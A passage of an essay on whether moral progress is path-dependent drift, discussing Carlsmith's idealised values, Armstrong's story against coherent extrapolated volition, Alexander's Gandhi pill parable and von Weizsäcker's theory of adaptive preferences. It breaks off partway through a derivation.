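# Moral progress as path-dependent drift

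## What it means for moral progress to be drift

Moral progress is change for the better in what people believe is right or in how they treat one another. The usual examples are the abolition of chattel slavery, votes for women, the end of foot-binding and the decline of cruel punishments. Philosophers were suspicious of the idea for much of the twentieth century, but took it up again from the 1980s. *Moral progress* (Sauer, Blunden and colleagues, 2021) surveys the literature since then, much of which is about what makes a change an improvement and how improvements happen.

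A slightly separate worry from those in that literature concerns long sequences of changes. Suppose a society revises its values in small steps, and the people who take each step think it an improvement. After enough steps, their descendants hold values that the first people would have rejected, or would not have counted as moral values at all. The descendants will probably call the overall change progress, and they may be right. But they would probably have said the same wherever they had ended up, so their judgment does not settle whether the society learned something or merely drifted. The same could happen to one person over a lifetime.

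Some vocabulary helps. The starting values are those a society has before the first change, and the endpoint is what it has after the last change under consideration. A step is locally endorsed when the people who hold the values just before it approve of it. Drift is cumulative change of values that no standard guides, however good each step seems. (The economist Robin Hanson gives the word another sense. His "cultural drift", which *Considerations on Cultural Drift* discusses, is a slide into maladaptive behaviour when selection among cultures becomes too weak. A culture could drift morally and thrive.)

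### Progress in belief and in practice

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell (2018) define moral progress as betterment relative to the status quo. They reject the view, common among older writers, that it is movement toward a destination. Their definition compares each state of affairs only with the one before, so it leaves room for the problem of drift. Their safeguard is that "better" means closer to valid moral norms, whoever is judging. But people deciding on a step must judge validity with the values they already have.

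For Sauer and colleagues, whether a change counts as moral progress also depends on how it came about. Homicide in Europe fell roughly fiftyfold over five and a half centuries. If this happened only because stronger states punished killers and markets rewarded peaceable dealing, then in the strictest sense they distinguish it was an improvement from a moral point of view but not moral progress, because nobody's moral capacities brought it about. A looser sense includes changes that people made from self-interest, but neither sense includes a plague dying out by itself. Musschenga and Meynen (2017) similarly argue that an architect who alters a design at random and happens to get a better house has not made progress in designing it. By that standard, a society that drifted into better values would have been lucky but would not have made moral progress. Sauer and colleagues report that other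 philosophers count any morally desirable change as moral progress, so the dispute is partly about what the term means.

In *The Idea of Moral Progress*, Moody-Adams (1999) describes progress in belief as a deeper grasp of moral concepts that people already have, such as justice, and progress in practice as building that understanding into behaviour and institutions. In her standard case, insight comes before reform. Julia Hermann doubts this order in *Moral progress in beliefs and practices*. She argues that people work out what justice means partly by drafting laws, trying policies and running into new injustices, and that some of these changes begin as matters of expediency. If Hermann is right, a practice that people adopted for convenience can shape the beliefs they use to judge the next proposal. This is one common way for a series of changes to drift from its starting point, but it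 is also a common way to learn.

### Why approval need not carry along a chain

Suppose a moral attitude, such as how much weight animals' interests deserve against human convenience, is measured on a scale from 0 to 100. Wherever people stand on it, they approve of moves of up to 10 points upward and reject any position more than 30 points from their own. They neither approve nor reject other positions, such as 25 for people at 0.

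Suppose people reject any moral position more than 30 points from their own. A society at 0 approves of a move to 10 and makes it, then does the same for moves to 20, 30 and 40. People approve of each step when they take it, but those at 0 would reject 40, and those at 40 would reject 0, because the two positions are more than 30 points apart. Nobody made a mistake by their own standards. Everyone applied the same limit, measured from the position they held at the time.

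Smaller steps of equal size only delay the result. With steps of 5 points, the society passes the limit on the seventh step. It never passes the limit if the steps shrink fast enough. Steps of 10 points, then 5, then 2.5 and so on never add up to more than 20, so the people at 0 never come to reject where the society ends up.

Approval differs here from a relation like "taller than". If Ben is taller than Ann and Carla is taller than Ben, then Carla is taller than Ann, because one ruler serves for all three. *Values Form a Shifting Landscape (and why you might care)*, an essay whose author calls the model in it oversimplified, offers a way to write the difference down. Each value system gives every value system, itself included, a number for how desirable it would be to adopt that system and stick with it. Write f(A, B) for the desirability of B by the lights of A. Then:

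- A approves of B when f(A, B) > f(A, A).
- B approves of C when f(B, C) > f(B, B).
- A rejects C when f(A, C) < f(A, A).

All of these can be true at once because A's ratings need not match B's. If A and B rated everything alike, these could not all be true, because C would score above B and B above A, so C would have to score above A. In this model, approval therefore fails to be transitive only where ratings change as people's values do.

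The essay describes a slightly different kind of drift, in which a person is indifferent to each small change, but the changes add up to a large one. Approval at every step seems more troubling, because people who think they are improving have a reason to keep going.

Rejecting an outlook is also milder than failing to recognise it as a moral one. A believer can reject the ethics of a rival religion and still see it as an ethics. The recognised values are the outlooks that holders of the starting values would accept as moral outlooks, whether or not they share them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives an extreme example of an endpoint outside that range. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith 2021) examines the theory that what is good, relative to a person, depends on that person's idealised values, which are what they would value after ideal reflection with full information. Carlsmith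 imagines his own idealised self with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being's perfect world consists of light ricocheting among tiny mirror-like machines, which are probably not conscious, and he insists that preferring a world of happy puppies would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith cannot tell whether such a successor has seen something precious or gone badly wrong. The example is uncomfortable for him because he is sympathetic to the theory.

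### Path dependence, convergence and moral truth

On the scale described, a society that starts at 0 and one that starts at 60 both move toward 100 and, given enough steps, meet there. This is convergence, in which different starting values or different paths lead to the same endpoint. Convergence can happen even if people at 0 reject the endpoint their descendants will reach.

If people instead approve of moves of up to 10 points in either direction, one society starting at 50 might reach 90 and its twin 10, depending only on which proposals happened to come up, and each would reject the other. This is path dependence, in which the endpoint depends on the order or accidents of the steps as well as on the start and the facts learned. Page (2006) recalls in *Path Dependence* that the idea began with the thought that a slight early advantage or a few chance shocks could change the course of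 history. An effect of order counts as path dependence only if it changes the endpoint. Two countries might address slavery and women's rights in opposite order, disagree for a century, and still settle in the same place.

Carlsmith suspects that reflection may be path-dependent. Someone who reads a certain novel before having a certain experience might end up with very different values from someone who does the two in reverse order. Ordinary life looks like this. In his example, a person meets Suzy, who loves the Stoics and is about to start a medical residency. The person moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and starts spending time with libertarians. Carlsmith allows that ideal reflection might remove the effects of such accidents. Even if it doesn't, he expects some limited agreement among his possible idealised selves, since few of them would devote themselves to eating bricks.

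The implications of path dependence depend partly on whether moral realism is true. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, and anti-realism denies this. For a realist, if two paths end in contradictory outlooks, at least one outlook contains an error, and there is a standard that a good sequence of changes would follow. People's approvals may not follow that standard, so drift is possible even if realism is true. An anti-realist needs a different standard. One candidate is idealised values, but path dependence is a serious problem for it, because if two equally good orders of reflection lead to different endpoints, no further fact determines which is right. Another candidate is the function that morality serves. Sauer and colleagues describe a view of this kind, on which norms improve when they get better at overcoming failures of altruism.

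Anti-realists need not regard all moral change as drift. In *The dynamics of moral progress* (2019), Hermann gives an account of progress that does not presuppose realism. Sauer goes further in *Moral Teleology* (2023), arguing that realism cannot account for moral progress.

Convergence between cultures is weaker evidence for moral truth than it first appears. In *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, Schwitzgebel (2025) contrasts a theory on which cultures' values wander at random with one on which they tend, slowly and with reversals, toward the best values. He adds a third possibility, suggested by François Kammerer, that capitalism might push every culture in the same direction for reasons unrelated to whether that direction is moral.

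### Three questions and three judges

Arguments about drift often run together whether it is possible, whether it has happened and whether anyone can prevent it.

The easiest claim to establish is that moral progress could be drift. The numerical scale shows that locally endorsed steps can lead to an endpoint that someone at the start would reject, and a thought experiment by Stuart Armstrong has the same structure. Very little about actual history follows from either. In the discussion under *Values Form a Shifting Landscape (and why you might care)*, the author grants that drift of the kind he drew is definitely possible, but that this does not mean it is happening to us. Showing that it is would require evidence of what people at the time approved, what they would have thought of later values, and whether anything besides accident steered the changes.

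A local rule compares a proposed change only with the values people hold just before it, so it does not prevent any of the steps from 0 to 40. An anchored rule compares the change with the starting values. If it forbids whatever people at 0 reject, the society can go as far as 30 but cannot take the next step.

Choosing between such rules means deciding whose judgement counts. The obvious candidates are the people at the start, the people taking each step, and the people at the end. In the example, these groups disagree: the people at the start reject 40, each group along the way approves of the next move, and the people at 40 reject 0. The same kind of disagreement can arise within one person's life. *Values Form a Shifting Landscape (and why you might care)* describes two meat-eaters, Leela and Morty, who would both prefer to be vegan. After the change, Leela would be glad of it, but Morty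 would regret it.

None of the three groups can be relied on to judge the change. People at the start may lack the ideas they would need. Buchanan and Powell give sexual harassment as an example of a new moral concept. Its victims once had no words for the wrong, and people without the concept might judge as they do only because they lack it. People in the middle judge a single step and may never consider the total change.

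People living at the end of a period of moral change know the most about how it turned out, but that change also made them who they are. Schwitzgebel gives the sceptic's argument that anyone who accepts the prevailing values of the day will, almost by definition, find them closer to correct than earlier ones. A Spartan warrior or a Virginia planter would have said the same of the values of his own day. Schwitzgebel notes a complication, which is that people perennially complain that the young fall short of some better past. Carlsmith argues more harshly that someone brainwashed into an absurd goal could easily come to see the brainwashing as enlightenment. Moral change can therefore easily win the approval of the people it shaped, although that is no reason to think their approval wrong.

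### Regress, force and getting stuck

People sometimes behave worse than before and know it. A government that brings back torture may call it a shameful necessity, and its citizens may agree that it is shameful. When people recognise regress in this way, reformers can appeal to their shame. Drift comes without that warning because people endorse each step locally. Some famous complaints of moral decline are closer to describing drift, because the critics thought they saw damage that most of their contemporaries did not. Sauer and colleagues mention Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that modern notions of right and wrong made no sense without the divine law that had once supported them, and Alasdair MacIntyre, who thought the Enlightenment had left Western morality incoherent.

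Force is different again. Conquerors, censors and brainwashers can change a population's values, and the grandchildren may sincerely approve of the result, but the people who held the earlier values never did. It is hard to say exactly what counts as force. Carlsmith imagines an altruist who learns that a certain novel, free of falsehoods and logical errors, would turn him into an egoist. It is unclear whether reading it would give him an insight or be an attack on his values. One proposed test is whether the method of persuasion would have worked for any message. Carlsmith points out that love of one's home town fails this test, since someone raised elsewhere would have loved a different town, yet few people regard such love as brainwashing.

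A society can also get stuck, which is close to the opposite of drift. A society at 50 might think 80 is better than 50 but that 40 and 60 are both worse. If it can move only in small steps, it stays at 50. *Values Form a Shifting Landscape (and why you might care)* calls such a position a stable point, and an attractor if it also draws in values from the surrounding area. Several societies could therefore converge on the same mediocre position and take their agreement as evidence that they had got something right. Precautions against drift can also leave a society stuck. The anchored rule that stops a society at 30 works as its designers intended, but if the right position is 70, it also prevents the society from getting there.

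## Thought experiments in which every step is approved

The scale from 0 to 100 shows how a chain of approved changes can end somewhere that the people at its start would reject, but it doesn't show why anyone would want the next step. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, wrote a story that does, *Mahatma Armstrong: CEVed to death* (2013). He wrote it to argue against coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a proposal about artificial intelligence, and it makes little sense to a reader who doesn't know the proposal.

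The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed CEV in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), as an answer to what people should have an extremely powerful machine do if they could make it do anything. He proposed that it work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together, and that it act where those imagined people agree. In the simplest case, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would not help him. CEV extends this idea from supplying one missing fact to imagining broad improvements in people's knowledge, thinking and character. Part of the motive is humility about present values. Arbital's later account of the proposal, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives the example of ancient Greeks who program such a machine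 with their own values and ask it for glorious deaths in battle.

Yudkowsky expected some of the results to look strange. He used "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. At a short distance Fred would readily agree, at a medium distance he would first need a long education, and at a long distance he would find the wish incomprehensible. Yudkowsky wanted the machine to be warier of acting on distant wishes. He warned that extrapolating someone's wish to be a better person, the wish that begins Armstrong's story, could add a great deal of distance.

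### Seven Armstrongs

The first Armstrong wants to be more altruistic and to value other people more. The second has achieved this and wants to go further, so he turns himself into a perfectly altruistic utilitarian toward human beings, giving everyone's welfare equal weight and trying to maximise the total. He also raises his concern for animals. The third wonders why he should value animals less than people. He can't find a good answer, so he extends equal concern to all sentient creatures.

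The fourth Armstrong notices that nobody has defined sentience clearly and that the boundary seems arbitrary, so he decides to care about all living things. The fifth has the same trouble with life, since viruses are hard to classify, and he resolves to value everything worthwhile, including art and beauty. The sixth asks what makes a thing worthwhile. Since the right beholder might find beauty in anything, he makes himself value everything. The seventh is in turmoil because animals keep eating other animals and destroying valuable rocks. He concludes that the most moral thing he can do is try to destroy all life and then keep the remaining objects in a world of stasis.

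Armstrong claims only that this could happen to him, and that he would therefore want his starting values to win wherever they clash badly with the values at the end. He thinks people may trust the person they want to be to do the right things without trusting that person to want to be the right person, especially several levels in. He also thinks the seventh Armstrong's descent from the first counts for little by itself, because torturers could probably get him to accept any values.

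An imaginary opponent protests that torture is a poor comparison, because the seventh Armstrong lies at the end of a path that the first wanted to follow. Armstrong thanks him for the warning and says he must now change the path. He isn't sure what to give up, because altruism, control over his own motives and learning more all sounded good.

This answer is clever but does little damage to CEV. CEV asks what people would want if they knew more, so it should also tell them where their wishes lead, since that is a fact too. A commenter on the post proposed that the machine refuse any first change whose eventual results the person objects to now, but immediately saw the drawback that a profound racist would never come to hold values that weren't racist.

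### Finding the forbidden step

Readers argued about the story in the discussion below it, and one proposed showing the sequence to the machine as an example of what CEV should not do. Yudkowsky answered in the voice of the machine, which registers the example and asks its human to identify the first forbidden transition and state a general rule against it. Somebody else continued the joke by having the human admit to not being smart enough and ask to be made a little smarter. The machine then asks for a general rule about which upgrades are safe.

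People tried to name the step where the sequence goes wrong. One picked the first, because getting several steps right without knowing what one was doing would be quite a coincidence. Another picked the last, because it is outright wrong while the earlier ones at least have reasons behind them. A third stopped at equal concern for all sentient creatures, arguing that such equality is impossible. Someone also suggested a general rule against automatically generalising "applause lights", words like "altruism" that win approval whatever they refer to. The advice is decent, but following it requires already being able to tell when the word has stopped referring to anything good.

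Yudkowsky's demand rules out repairing CEV with a few bad examples, because the machine would avoid this sequence but might still follow a similar one. It is a much weaker objection to Armstrong himself. Armstrong complained that he had no reason to trust extrapolation, and he still has none if neither he nor Yudkowsky, who invented CEV, can state the rule. He also doesn't need to find a first bad step to prefer his starting values, because he is comparing the two ends of the sequence. Similarly, removing enough grains from a heap of sand leaves no heap, even though nobody can say which grain made the difference.

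### Are the steps just bad arguments?

Several readers thought the problem was in the reasoning. One of them pointed out that altruism is concern for the welfare of others, and that the later Armstrongs mostly change what counts as an "other" rather than become more concerned. Whether they should depends on why they care about others. Someone who cares about increasing pleasure and reducing pain has grounds to include the higher animals, but not viruses, plants or rocks.

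The individual stages are not much better. The fourth Armstrong reasons that because sentience has no sharp boundary, it has no boundary, but living things could still differ in how sentient they are. The fifth decides to value all worthwhile things, which is circular because it only means that he will value whatever is valuable. The commenter who pointed this out added that the first Armstrong would probably not have made the mistake, so the fifth, supposedly the better thinker, should have been even less likely to make it.

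The finale has a problem even if everything does have value. A being who valued everything might confine life to its home planet instead of destroying it, because living things contain an enormous amount of genetic information that evolution would need billions of years to produce again. Another reader compared the seventh Armstrong to a shopper torn between brand-name cereal and the cheaper kind, who values both his money and the better cereal but does not burn down the store in response.

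These objections work well against the sequence as a forecast of what a wiser Armstrong would come to want. Armstrong replied that the example was purely illustrative and that unpersuaded readers should substitute a value drift of their own. That is fair as a point about structure, but someone still has to come up with the substitute, and it counts against careful reflection only if a careful person would take each of its steps.

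It also matters which part of CEV drives the sequence. If extrapolation only adds facts and arguments, a bad inference is a malfunction. But if it also makes people more as they wish they were, the first step needs no inference, because the first Armstrong wants to be more altruistic and the procedure makes him so. He explained in the discussion that by this he means acting on his altruistic desires more often, relative to his selfish ones, and feeling more attached to the outcomes he already ranks higher intellectually.

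The 2004 version of CEV includes such wishes explicitly. Arbital gives three core directions for extrapolating an individual: more knowledge, more consideration of arguments, and greater self-knowledge with some increase in self-control. The story's problem applies less to Arbital's version, but it still applies in part, because more self-control lets some parts of a person overrule others. Arbital concedes that this raises the question of which parts should.

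### The eighteenth-century objector

Lukas Gloor, who later wrote a series of essays on moral anti-realism, reacted differently to the post. He imagined a white man in the eighteenth century who opposes rights for black people because the same reasons would lead to rights for women. The man is right about where the argument leads, but his horror at the endpoint comes from false beliefs about the world, so it is not evidence against the argument.

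Gloor concluded that the first Armstrong has no say in the final result until he has gone through all the reasoning. He may dislike where his values lead, but through ignorance or error he may also not realize that they already imply something even more absurd. Population ethics, the study of how to value outcomes with different numbers of people in them, lends this some support. Gloor knew of no view in the field without highly counterintuitive conclusions, and another commenter answered that theorists had proved there can't be one. A strange endpoint is therefore not enough to show that someone made a mistake. Gloor readily agreed that Armstrong's sequence is ridiculous and that he would be virtually certain of a fault if CEV really produced it. But he was convinced by the reasoning at the separate stages, not by the conclusion.

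Gloor's reply refutes the inference from "I would abhor it now" to "it is wrong", but it does not show that a chain of approvals is trustworthy. The eighteenth-century man is a persuasive example because we can say what he got wrong without appealing to his descendants' disagreement with him, whereas the seventh Armstrong cannot identify any such error in the first.

Together, these objections leave Armstrong with a problem. If a stage contains a mistake, a better reasoner would avoid it, and if no stage does, the first Armstrong's horror may be due to ignorance. He needs a step that involves neither a mistake nor a discovery. A possible example comes from a newcomer to the site, who asked readers to imagine children who foresee that they will one day care more about work and less about play, and who set out to solve "the problem of growing up". The newcomer meant to make Armstrong's worry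 look childish. Somebody replied that adults mostly attend to work because they have to, and that the best values might involve only as much work as is needed to secure plenty of harmless play. On that view, the change in what the children care about is partly adaptation to circumstances, and calling it wisdom gives the adults too much credit.

One commenter said that if his extrapolated opinion turned out to be chaotic drift, he must be extrapolating it wrong. The word "extrapolate" can be used that way, but then it applies only to successes, and nobody following the procedure could tell from the inside whether they were extrapolating.

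### Gandhi and the pills

A year before Armstrong's post, the essayist Scott Alexander (2012) published a story that avoids both objections. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, somebody offers Gandhi a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He refuses, and would refuse even for a million dollars, because he is a pacifist and doesn't want people to die. He is then offered a million dollars to take a pill that makes him only 1% less reluctant to kill. With 99% of his reluctance left, he still wouldn't murder anybody, and the money could save lives, so he accepts. Then he gets the same offer again.

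The original Gandhi might decide to take five pills and stop, because 95% of his reluctance to kill is the lowest level at which he can be sure of staying loyal to his ideals. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill has only 95% of the original reluctance and minds the prospect of 90% somewhat less. Suppose every Gandhi is comfortable with a successor whose reluctance is up to 5 points lower than his own. The first takes five pills, the 95% Gandhi takes another five, and so on. After a hundred pills he has a hundred million dollars and no reluctance left, and he is killing everything in sight on the streets of Delhi.

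Gandhi makes no error of reasoning, so thinking more carefully would not have revealed a flaw. He also learns nothing, since the pills contain no facts or arguments, and nobody could tell the original Gandhi that he would see the merits of murder if he understood it better. Each pill changes the standard by which he judges the next offer, and his approval changes with it.

The Gandhi story is clearer, but it is no longer about moral progress. Each Gandhi thinks that the pill will make him slightly worse and that the payment makes up for it, whereas each Armstrong thinks his successor's values are better than his own. This difference could matter in practice, because a society that knows it is trading away its principles, even on good terms, has more reason to track how much it has given up than one that thinks it is improving.

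Even if Gandhi knows about the danger, refusing the first pill seems odd, because he would behave almost exactly as before and have a million dollars to give away. Alexander suggests that Gandhi bind himself in advance to stop at five pills, but admits that the 95% Gandhi would be eager to set a new limit at 90%. Alexander says real cases resemble the story when each change in the rules also changes people's opinions about how the rules should change. He guesses that the Catholic Church may think this way about its traditions, since giving up one practice may lead people to respect tradition less and want to give up others.

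Alexander gives a smaller example from his own life. He starts a computer game meaning to stop at midnight, but at midnight he thinks ten more minutes will hardly matter, and he keeps reasoning this way until sunrise. Here the passage of time takes the place of the pill. But he expects to be miserable the next day, and wishing he had gone to bed would be some evidence that staying up was a mistake. If the pills work as intended, Gandhi has no such regret after his last one.

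### Galaxy Joe

Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* applies the difficulty to reflection itself. Carlsmith calls the idealised self who rejects the happy puppies "galaxy Joe". He made this self so large because theories of idealised values usually require the ideal self to have full information, or at least all the relevant information. No human brain could hold that much, so the ideal self would be closer to a god than to the better-read version of themselves that people tend to picture.

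When the ordinary Joe asks what the machines are for, galaxy Joe can explain only with concepts that humans can't grasp, though he tries "kind of like happiness" and mentions abstract jazz. Joe can't understand the answer well enough to be appalled by it, whereas the first Armstrong understands what the seventh wants and is appalled. In Yudkowsky's terms, galaxy Joe's wish lies at a long distance, but that scale doesn't cover the seventh Armstrong's wish, which is perfectly intelligible and still unacceptable.

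Joe cannot check whether galaxy Joe has kept his values. Carlsmith compares him with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose programmers wrote "maximise paperclips" in a known place in its design. They could make Clippy vastly more intelligent and look in the same place to confirm that the goal was still there. Human beings have no such place, only a tangle of beliefs, habits, wishes and ways of thinking. The theory introduces idealisation to turn this tangle into a definite set of values, so there is no earlier set to compare the result with.

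The worry is easier to see with a dog, Fido. Someone deciding whether to put Fido down could in principle ask what Fido would want with full information and a brain able to hold it. Carlsmith finds it strange to give that creature much authority over what Fido truly values, and he asks what makes the human case different. He admits that this is more a hazy unease than a precise objection. Humans reflect on their values and dogs presumably don't, which seems relevant, but the gap between a person and a galaxy-sized mind may be large enough to outweigh that difference.

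Smaller steps raise the same question. An altruist reads a novel and becomes an egoist without making any identifiable mistake. Carlsmith adds an example suggested by Carl Shulman, a machine that produces bliss. People who spend time in it regularly come out believing that time in such machines is the highest good. The machine strongly rewards their brains, but not in a way that differs in kind from travel or falling in love. They may have become addicts who endorse their addiction, or they may have discovered how good an experience everyone else is missing.

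The novel and the machine are much better substitutes for the seven stages than Armstrong's own, because neither contains a bad argument for a commenter to find. Gloor could still say that the altruist had been ignorant of what being an egoist is like. That may be true, but the only evidence for it is how people feel after they have changed.

### The order of experiences

In the 1990s, many philosophers held that a life is good for someone if she would choose it with full information. David Sobel raised a related difficulty in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) by asking how she could get that information. She may have to live a life to know what it is like, and she would need to do this for each life open to her before comparing them. If she lives them one after another and remembers them, the earlier lives affect how she experiences the later ones. Sobel's example is an Amish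 life, whose character may partly consist in knowing little of the alternatives. Someone who remembers many other lives can't find out what that is like. She might instead forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but there is little reason to expect one settled reaction from a person in that condition.

Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) turned attention to the person doing the comparing. How a fact strikes her depends on her temperament and past experience, and learning enough facts may change both. The order in which she learns them can therefore affect what kind of judge she becomes. Rosati doubted that such a judge would necessarily have authority over the person she was before she learned them.

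Carlsmith is readier to suppose that galaxy Joe could learn everything, but he suspects the order in which Joe learned it would still matter. He thinks followers of David Hume should have expected this. Hume held that people can learn from facts how to reach their ends, but not which ends to have. If the facts Joe knows today can't settle what he should want for its own sake, all the facts together won't settle it either. Galaxy Joe will still have to choose between conflicting intuitions, and his choice may depend on how he got there.

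Reflective equilibrium does not remove the problem. One of Armstrong's commenters recommended it as a more conservative method than CEV. As he understood them, extrapolation changes a person's lower desires to match her higher ones, whereas reflective equilibrium can change both, so she can reach consistency with less change overall. That seems likely to reduce how much people's values change. But somebody still has to decide how much weight to give a simple theory against a stubborn intuition. In physics, we can learn from experience which ways of weighing such things lead to the truth. On the view Carlsmith is examining, there is no separate moral truth against which to check them.

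Carlsmith thinks it is a substantial assumption that each person already has a way of deciding such things, which idealisation only has to run. He imagines a man, Bob, who plans to settle his values through a moral parliament, an assembly in which representatives of different outlooks negotiate and vote. The kind of parliament he sets up might depend on the weather, his breakfast, or which books he read first. One could ask Bob in which of these circumstances his choice best represents what he really intends, but his answer might also depend on circumstances like these.

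### Why the endorsement of the resulting self is too cheap

Carlsmith argues that we set too easy a test for the routes if we call a process of reflection good whenever a person would choose it after going through it. Many processes with incompatible results would pass. Someone whom a process leaves caring above all about paperclips will judge it excellent, much as brainwashed people may take their brainwashing for enlightenment. Carlsmith compares the test to saying that the best voting procedure is the one that the best voting procedure would select.

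Failing the test would be more informative than passing it. If people come out of a process wishing they had never gone in, as Alexander expected to feel about his night of gaming, they have given at least some evidence against it. Passing is weak evidence because it is so easy, and everybody in stories like Armstrong's does it.

The alternative is to let people's present attitudes determine the process. Carlsmith describes a woman who wants a co-worker to suffer and wishes that she did not want this. Both desires are hers, so anyone who claims that her ideal self would lose the cruel one must explain why her wish to be rid of it should take priority. Treating her present views about reflection as final is also a problem, because she may be wrong about those too. Some people, for example, would happily adopt a method that fixed their beliefs early and left them permanently ignorant.

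Carlsmith considers whether the remedy is to check every step more carefully, as people usually do with important decisions. He imagines ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years and taking no step of reasoning that another ten copies would reject after thinking about that step for a thousand years. He then asks why it shouldn't be a hundred copies or a billion years, and who checks the checkers. In practice, one can stop somewhere sensible. Stopping is harder to justify under the theory that the output of the fully ideal process is what makes something valuable, because he can think of a more thorough process than any he describes.

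### Hoping for partial convergence

Carlsmith still hopes that different processes of reflection might agree in the limit, when no further thinking or checking would change the result, and he offers a fallback in case they don't. Many useful concepts have vague edges. Some people are bald, for example, even though nobody can say exactly how much hair a person needs to not be bald. In the same way, the partial agreement he expects among his idealised selves might be enough to make them worth deferring to. By his present standards, the world any of them would make might be better than the one he would make without reflecting further.

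CEV relies on agreement of this limited kind. According to Arbital, nearly everyone's extrapolated wishes would probably rule out turning people into paperclips but leave pizza toppings unsettled, so the machine should prevent the first and not interfere with the second. A commenter on Armstrong's post applied the idea within a single person, saying he would trust whatever he wanted under almost any reasonable extrapolation. He thought this almost certainly included an end to involuntary human death, but was less sure about animals further down the food chain. This rule would keep the early Armstrongs' regard for other people and probably discard the seventh's plan, since so few extrapolations lead to it. Someone would still have to decide which extrapolations are reasonable.

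Agreement might also come from the process rather than from anything the participants shared. Another of Armstrong's readers observed that if reflection leads from a vast number of starting values to a small set of endpoints, the procedure determines the result more than the starting values do, and added that objective morality might exist after all. Someone then supposed ten trillion starting points and a thousand endpoints, and called such a process clearly flawed. A third reader saw no flaw, since most searches for a good solution have far fewer acceptable endings than places to begin. One would have to know why the paths converge to decide between these views, because the number of starting points and endpoints is not enough.

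Eight years later, in the comments on Carlsmith's essay, Gloor was warier than he had been with Armstrong. He thinks one argument for betting on convergence works only for people whose values are still largely unformed. Its proponents say the bet is rational because if the various procedures agree, anyone who ignored them has missed something, and if they disagree, all outcomes are on the same footing and nothing is lost. Gloor objects that someone who holds firm convictions after reflecting as well as she can may give up something worth fighting for in exchange for a procedure's rather arbitrary output. Carlsmith replied that caution about idealisation might be reasonable quite generally, including for people who are uncertain.

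In the essay Carlsmith goes further, saying that even complete convergence wouldn't oblige anyone to obey. A friend had told him he was distressed by the thought that his own idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend can reject this Voldemort-like self and the parts of himself that produced it. What the friend would become under ideal conditions is one more fact about him, and he still has to decide how to respond to it. Armstrong gave his imaginary opponent nearly the same answer on learning where his altruism would lead.

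## Mathematical results on chains of improvements

Economists usually judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's preferences, which they assume stay fixed. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker (2013) compares judging a policy that also changes what people want to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table. He first published on the problem in 1971, and he thinks we can still speak of improvement if preferences change in one particular way.

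His theorems are about consumption. A "basket" is a list of the quantities of goods a person consumes. The person moves from one basket to the next, approves of each move by the tastes he has at the time, and then acquires new tastes. A chain of moral changes has the same structure, with moral outlooks in place of baskets.

### Getting used to things

If someone keeps consuming the same basket, x, his tastes settle down over time, whatever they were at first. Von Weizsäcker calls these settled tastes the preferences induced by x. In the simpler of two models, the "class room model", tastes settle in a single period, so today's tastes depend only on yesterday's basket. In the other, tastes change continuously and approach the induced preferences gradually.

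Preferences are adaptive if anyone who prefers y to x when used to x still prefers y to x when used to y, and the same holds for finding y at least as good as x. For instance, a Berliner with adaptive preferences who would rather live in Paris will still prefer Paris after moving there. Fixed preferences meet the condition trivially, so the theory includes the traditional one as a special case. Von Weizsäcker also calls this "preference conservatism", because people with adaptive preferences value what they have more than they would if they had something else. The Prussian kings had to work hard to make their subjects eat potatoes, but once the Prussians were used to potatoes, they preferred them to the alternatives.

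This makes it hard to compare two baskets, A and B, because people used to A may prefer A while people used to B prefer B. Von Weizsäcker suggests looking at the routes between them. If small steps lead from A to B, each an improvement for the person who takes it, and no such steps lead back, he would call B superior to A "in a certain sense". He calls such a chain an improvement sequence, a finite list of baskets in which people prefer each basket to the one before, given the preferences that the earlier basket induced. A sequence of locally endorsed moral changes has the same form.

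### When the chain cannot return to its start

The suggestion fails if improvement sequences can go in a circle, because then A would be superior to B and B to A. *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (von Weizsäcker 2005), which presents an earlier version of the theory, describes a person for whom this could easily happen. His preferences are "anti-adaptive", so getting used to something makes him like it less compared with other things. Once he has moved away from a basket, he starts to like it more again, so somebody could lead him around the same circle repeatedly while he felt better off after every move.

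A person with adaptive preferences who has moved from x to y never wants to go straight back, but adaptive preferences don't by themselves rule out a chain of improvements that eventually returns to x. Von Weizsäcker gives a counterexample with three baskets, which is easier to follow with cities in place of his letters.

| Used to living in | Likes best | Second | Least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin | Paris | Berlin | Rome |
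| Paris | Rome | Paris | Berlin |
| Rome | Berlin | Rome | Paris |

Each row is a consistent ranking. The preferences are also adaptive, because the Berliner who prefers Paris to Berlin still does once he is a Parisian, and the same holds for the moves from Paris to Rome and from Rome to Berlin. Yet he goes from Berlin to Paris to Rome and back to Berlin, and each move is an improvement. A society could cycle through three moral outlooks in the same way, approving of each reform both beforehand and after getting used to it.

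Theorem 1 gives three conditions under which adaptive preferences prevent circles. The first is continuity: a slight change in the baskets or in the person's tastes does not reverse a clear preference. The second is non-satiation: people prefer a basket with more of every good. The third, regularity, concerns the curve that joins a basket to all the others a person likes exactly as much. For two different sets of tastes, the curves through the same basket must either coincide or meet nowhere else.

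These conditions are enough when there are two goods. With more than two, von Weizsäcker also assumes that if someone can get from x to z by way of y, he can also get there by way of some mixture of x and z. The theorem doesn't cover the three cities because nobody can move gradually from one to another.

The full proof is long, but von Weizsäcker gives a short one for a special case. Suppose we could measure how well off a person is with a number, even across changes in taste, and that any given basket makes him best off when he is used to it. Write U(x; y) for how well off he is with x when he is used to y. Then for an improvement sequence that begins with x₀, x₁ and x₂:

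U(x₀; x₀) < U(x₁; x₀) ≤ U(x₁; x₁) < U(x₂; x₁) ≤ U(x₂; x₂), and so on.

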